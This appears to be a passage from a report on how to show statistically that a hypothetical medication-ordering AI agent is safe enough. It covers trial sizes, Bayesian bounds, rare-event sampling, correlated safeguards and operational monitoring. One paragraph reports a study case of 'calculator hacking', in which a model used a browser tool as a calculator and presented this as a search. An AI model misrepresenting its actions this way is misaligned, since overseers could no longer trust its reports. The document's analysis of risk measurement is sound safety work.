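| 1 million patients for 110 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

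Even a year without incident among 10,000 patients would still be consistent with a risk three times the limit for the public. The health service can't get the evidence in the last row without first giving the agent to everyone.

### Which patients, which deaths and which version

The bound applies to the average patient. If 10,000 of the patients have failing kidneys, that group needs 30 years to accumulate 300,000 patient-years. The most exposed groups are often small, so evidence about them accumulates more slowly.

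The operator also has to know which deaths the agent caused. If 1% of the patients die each year from any cause, about 3,000 die during the 110 days. That number could easily vary by 50 or more by chance, so three extra deaths wouldn't be noticeable. Doctors would have to investigate individual deaths, and if they recognised only half of those the agent caused, the trial would have to last twice as long. A fault shared by all the copies that occurs once in 1,000 years would almost certainly not appear in the trial.

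An update weakens the evidence further. If the developer replaces the model every month, each version takes only 600 million actions, and the best bound is 5 in a billion, more than three times the limit. Evidence from the old version still has some value if the new one is similar, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. They also warn that there is no upper bound on how much harm a bad fix can do, and they see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

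A change in how people use the agent has the same effect as a change in the agent. A trial that runs from June to September includes no winter flu season. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that the usual error bounds hold for random samples, and that almost no collection of test images is a random sample. They allow an exception for collections such as every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, which can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays if these change little from year to year. Likewise, a complete record of the medication agent's actions is good evidence about the same health service next year but weak evidence about another country's.

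### The classic argument against testing

Long before language models, engineers asked how to show that a flight-control program was safe enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program that may fail with a probability of 1 in a billion during a 10-hour flight, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait over a million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

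Copies of an AI agent cost much less than flight computers, so part of this argument does not apply to the medication agent. But its million copies gather their evidence by treating patients, who are exposed to the risk while it is still being measured.

Butler and Finelli also offer an answer to Khlaaf's objection that software doesn't fail at random. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. A failure rate therefore describes the program together with its surroundings.

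They allow one exception. Testers may be able to test a system enough if it makes decisions slowly in real life but can be run quickly in tests. The medication agent, which takes 20 actions a day, is an example. If a simulated action took ten seconds, 10,000 computers could run 2.2 billion in 25 days. But somebody has to decide whether each action was right, which can take longer than the action. Simulated patients would also have to resemble real ones, even in their rarest combinations of illness and drugs.

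Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system in which the estimated average time to the next failure rose almost fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across a million copies of the medication agent, such a fault would cause about 200 errors a year.

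### Adding what the developer already knows

The rule of three uses only the trial's results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini show that for someone who starts with no opinion, a period without failure gives only even odds of another failure-free period of the same length. After 110 days without a death, this person should think there is a 50% chance that the agent will kill someone within the next 110 days.

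A stronger prior shortens the trial, but the developer has to justify it. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later refinement, asks for less than a complete prior. The developer states only a confidence θ that the risk per action is at most some goal g, which is stricter than the limit p. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement, with the good cases exactly at g and the bad cases just above p. After n actions without a death, the confidence that the agent meets its limit is at least:

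θe^(−gn) ÷ (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose the medication agent's goal is a tenth of its limit. If the developer is 90% confident beforehand that the agent meets the goal, about 30 death-free days raise the developer's confidence that it meets the limit to 95%. If the developer is initially 50% confident that the agent meets the goal, reaching 95% takes about 119 days, slightly longer than under the rule of three.

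The 90% is hard to justify. One source of evidence is the developer's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the developer would need eight earlier agents that all met the goal, and would have needed an enormous trial of each one to show that it did.

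### Counting errors instead of deaths

Errors are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. If 1 in 1,000 errors causes a death, the medication agent is allowed at most 1 error per 730,000 actions without safeguards. By the rule of three, 2.2 million actions with no errors would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 20 person-years, which a health service could afford.

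This method avoids the need for a trial a thousand times larger, but it relies on an assumption about how often errors kill. Records of human prescribing errors might provide an estimate, but an AI agent's errors could be deadlier. If 1 in 100 errors killed, rather than 1 in 1,000, the same 2.2 million correct actions would support only a limit ten times looser. Estimating deaths from near misses has the same weakness, because a change that prevents many harmless errors may not prevent the fatal ones.

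A developer can estimate error rates before release by replaying real work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last reply from past conversations, has the new model write another, and uses the rate of bad replies as a forecast. Across several releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

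The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports more mixed results. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to reduce.

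OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That rate is more than 3,000 times the medication agent's per-action limit, but only about four times the agent's allowed error rate, so a larger sample could make it possible to measure errors at the allowed rate. The replay would also need realistic replies from pharmacies and laboratories. OpenAI had another model imitate outside systems for coding agents, and a program that tried to distinguish the imitations from real runs did no better than chance.

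### Evidence from automated driving

Risk is easier to estimate for automated driving because the kilometre is a well-defined unit and governments already count road deaths. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe, a company would need 750 million kilometres without a death. All the traffic in Germany covers that distance in about nine hours, but a test fleet would take much longer. Showing that the cars are ten times safer would take 7.5 billion kilometres without a death.

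Gottschalk and colleagues then asked how much data it would take to test only the part of the system that recognises objects in camera images. They assumed people would want machines to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and that recognition errors could account for up to half of the permitted risk. Even in their best case, the test needed 1.5 trillion images. Paying people to label them would have cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. An AI system could do the labelling more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the system under test.

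Counting injuries instead of deaths reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100. As with the medication agent's errors, this helps only if the ratio of injuries to deaths is similar for automated cars and human drivers.

Werling and colleagues, who include engineers at BMW, call the attempt to prove safety by mileage alone the "approval trap". They describe how BMW instead built its case for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Engineers listed dangerous scenarios, measured how each component performed in them, and combined the results in a simulation. In the earlier example of three sensors that vote on whether to brake, the 1,000 trial encounters replaced about 100,000 for the whole system, if the sensors fail independently. The traffic-jam system's narrow operating conditions also help because they leave engineers fewer scenarios to list.

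### Making rare events less rare

A developer with access to the model's internal workings can look for fatal outputs more efficiently than by waiting for them. In importance sampling, the developer modifies a copy of the model to produce fatal outputs more often, then corrects for this by giving each one less weight. If the original would produce a certain fatal order 1 time in a billion and the copy produces it 1 time in 100, each occurrence from the copy counts as one ten-millionth of an occurrence.

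Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to measure how often models answer harmful requests. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Testing each request only once understated the risk. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one patient's file may be a poor guide to another's, or even to the same file in different words.

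Only one of these methods has estimated probabilities close to the medication agent's limit. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion and compared them with independent reference values. For the rarest events in the test that was easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

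An error of that size is impressively small for such rare events. But if the method estimated the medication agent's risk at exactly its limit and the true value was 16 times higher, the patient's yearly risk would exceed the limit for the public. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the events were features of the text, such as whether particular words appeared. A fatal order is harder to recognise. Because the method holds the input fixed, the developer would also have to repeat the estimate for many patients' files.

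Outside testers, who can't modify the model, can work up to a rare event in stages. They might first find the files on which the medication agent gets a dose wrong by a factor of two, then search near those for fivefold errors, and near those for tenfold ones. If each stage has a probability of 1 in 100 given the one before, the last has a probability of 1 in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this technique in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to excessively long answers from twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 tests. They generated the prompts artificially and say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

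The remaining option is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each of a few hundred test prompts would produce a harmful answer. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the set sizes they tried for misuse, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

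These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase, and going from a million tested actions to the medication agent's 7.3 billion a year would be a 7,300-fold increase. The agent's share is a tenth of the whole public limit, so if a forecast that just met the share were ten times too low, the agent alone would reach the whole limit.

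### Asking the model for the number

The simplest source of risk estimates is the agent's own language model. A developer can check these estimates when they are fairly large. If the model gives each of 10,000 orders a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, about 100 of them should be wrong. The same check at 1 in a billion would take billions of orders, and passing it at 1 in 100 wouldn't show that the model's much smaller estimates are accurate. Butler and Finelli made this argument about statistical models of reliability. Experiments can compare those models only where failures are common enough to observe, and a reliability model that does well there may do badly where failures are rare.

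An agent's error rate also limits how low its risk estimates can credibly go. Suppose the medication agent misreads 1 drug label in 10 million, and then rates the resulting order at 1 in a billion as usual because it sees nothing wrong. If 1 in 10 of these orders is fatal, the misreadings alone add a risk of 1 in 100 million to each action, ten times the agent's estimate. A second model could check the first, but it would sometimes be wrong too, so its error rate would set another lower limit.

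The estimates may still be good enough to rank actions. A developer could test whether orders with higher estimates contain more errors, and if so, send the top 1% to pharmacists. That would be 200,000 orders a day, the same number as the checks on dose changes.

### Why two safeguards may be little better than one

Test results for two safeguards can be multiplied to estimate a joint failure rate that would be hard to test directly, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose two programs each check 30,000 dangerous orders and miss none. By the rule of three, each misses at most about 1 in 10,000. Multiplying these rates suggests that both miss the same order at most about 1 time in 100 million, which would take 300 million dangerous orders to show directly.

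Littlewood and Strigini explain why this fails even for programs that have nothing in common, namely that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 dangerous order in 100 is hard to recognise. Each program misses 1 hard order in 100 and never misses an easy one, so each misses 1 in 10,000 overall. Even if the programs fail independently on the hard orders, the chance that both miss a given order is:

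1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

This is a hundred times what multiplying the overall rates would give. Gottschalk and colleagues show that if each program misses a fraction m of dangerous orders, and their misses have a correlation r, both programs miss a fraction of about rm + m². In this example r is only about 0.01. When they trained pairs of simple image classifiers, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74, even when the two had different designs and separate training data. At 0.6, both programs would miss about 1 dangerous order in 17,000, so the second would add very little.

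Proving that the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the two programs together. Butler and Finelli describe how easily a shorter test can mislead. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the joint failure rate at 1 in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too low.

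### What a developer can claim

A developer that can't show that its agent meets the required limit can still report the bound its evidence supports. For example, it might claim with 95% confidence that version 4 of the medication agent kills fewer than 3 in 100,000 patients a year, among adults without kidney disease in one health service. The regulator could then accept that looser limit while evidence accumulates, if the agent's benefits justify it, or restrict the agent to actions that can do less harm.

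Littlewood and Strigini quote a civil aviation certification standard that set no numerical requirements for software errors because no method could verify them. Certifiers looked for good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient evidence for a rate of 1 in a billion. IEC 61508, the standard behind safety integrity levels, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate rates that low, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

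The more promising approach is to design the system so that no piece of software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did this by never assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. For the medication agent, a developer could combine three modest claims:

1/10,000 actions wrong × 1/100 missed by the safeguard × 1/1,000 fatal = 1 in a billion

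This is within the per-action limit, and the evidence for each claim is feasible to collect. The rule of three requires 30,000 actions without an error, 300 errors that the safeguard always catches, and 3,000 missed errors that kill nobody. For 95% confidence in all three claims together, each number should be about a third higher. To avoid assuming independence again, the developer must test the safeguard on errors the agent really makes, and the 3,000 missed errors must be ones the safeguard really misses.

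The safeguard could be a short program at the pharmacy that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum for the drug and the patient's weight. A developer might prove mathematically that it follows its rules. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof covers only a formal description, so it wouldn't reveal that somebody had entered the wrong maximum. The program also couldn't stop a plausible dose of the wrong drug, which would need a different check.

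The operator can also check these claims against what it observes every day. If they are exactly right, the million copies take 2,000 wrong actions a day, the safeguard stops 1,980 of them, and about seven patients die each year. If the safeguard began to stop 4,000 a day, the operator would know almost at once that the agent had become less reliable, whereas noticing this from the deaths might take a year. A fall to 1,000 would be harder to interpret, because either the agent had improved or the safeguard had begun to miss errors. The operator could find out which by sending the safeguard some deliberately wrong orders that no pharmacy would fill.
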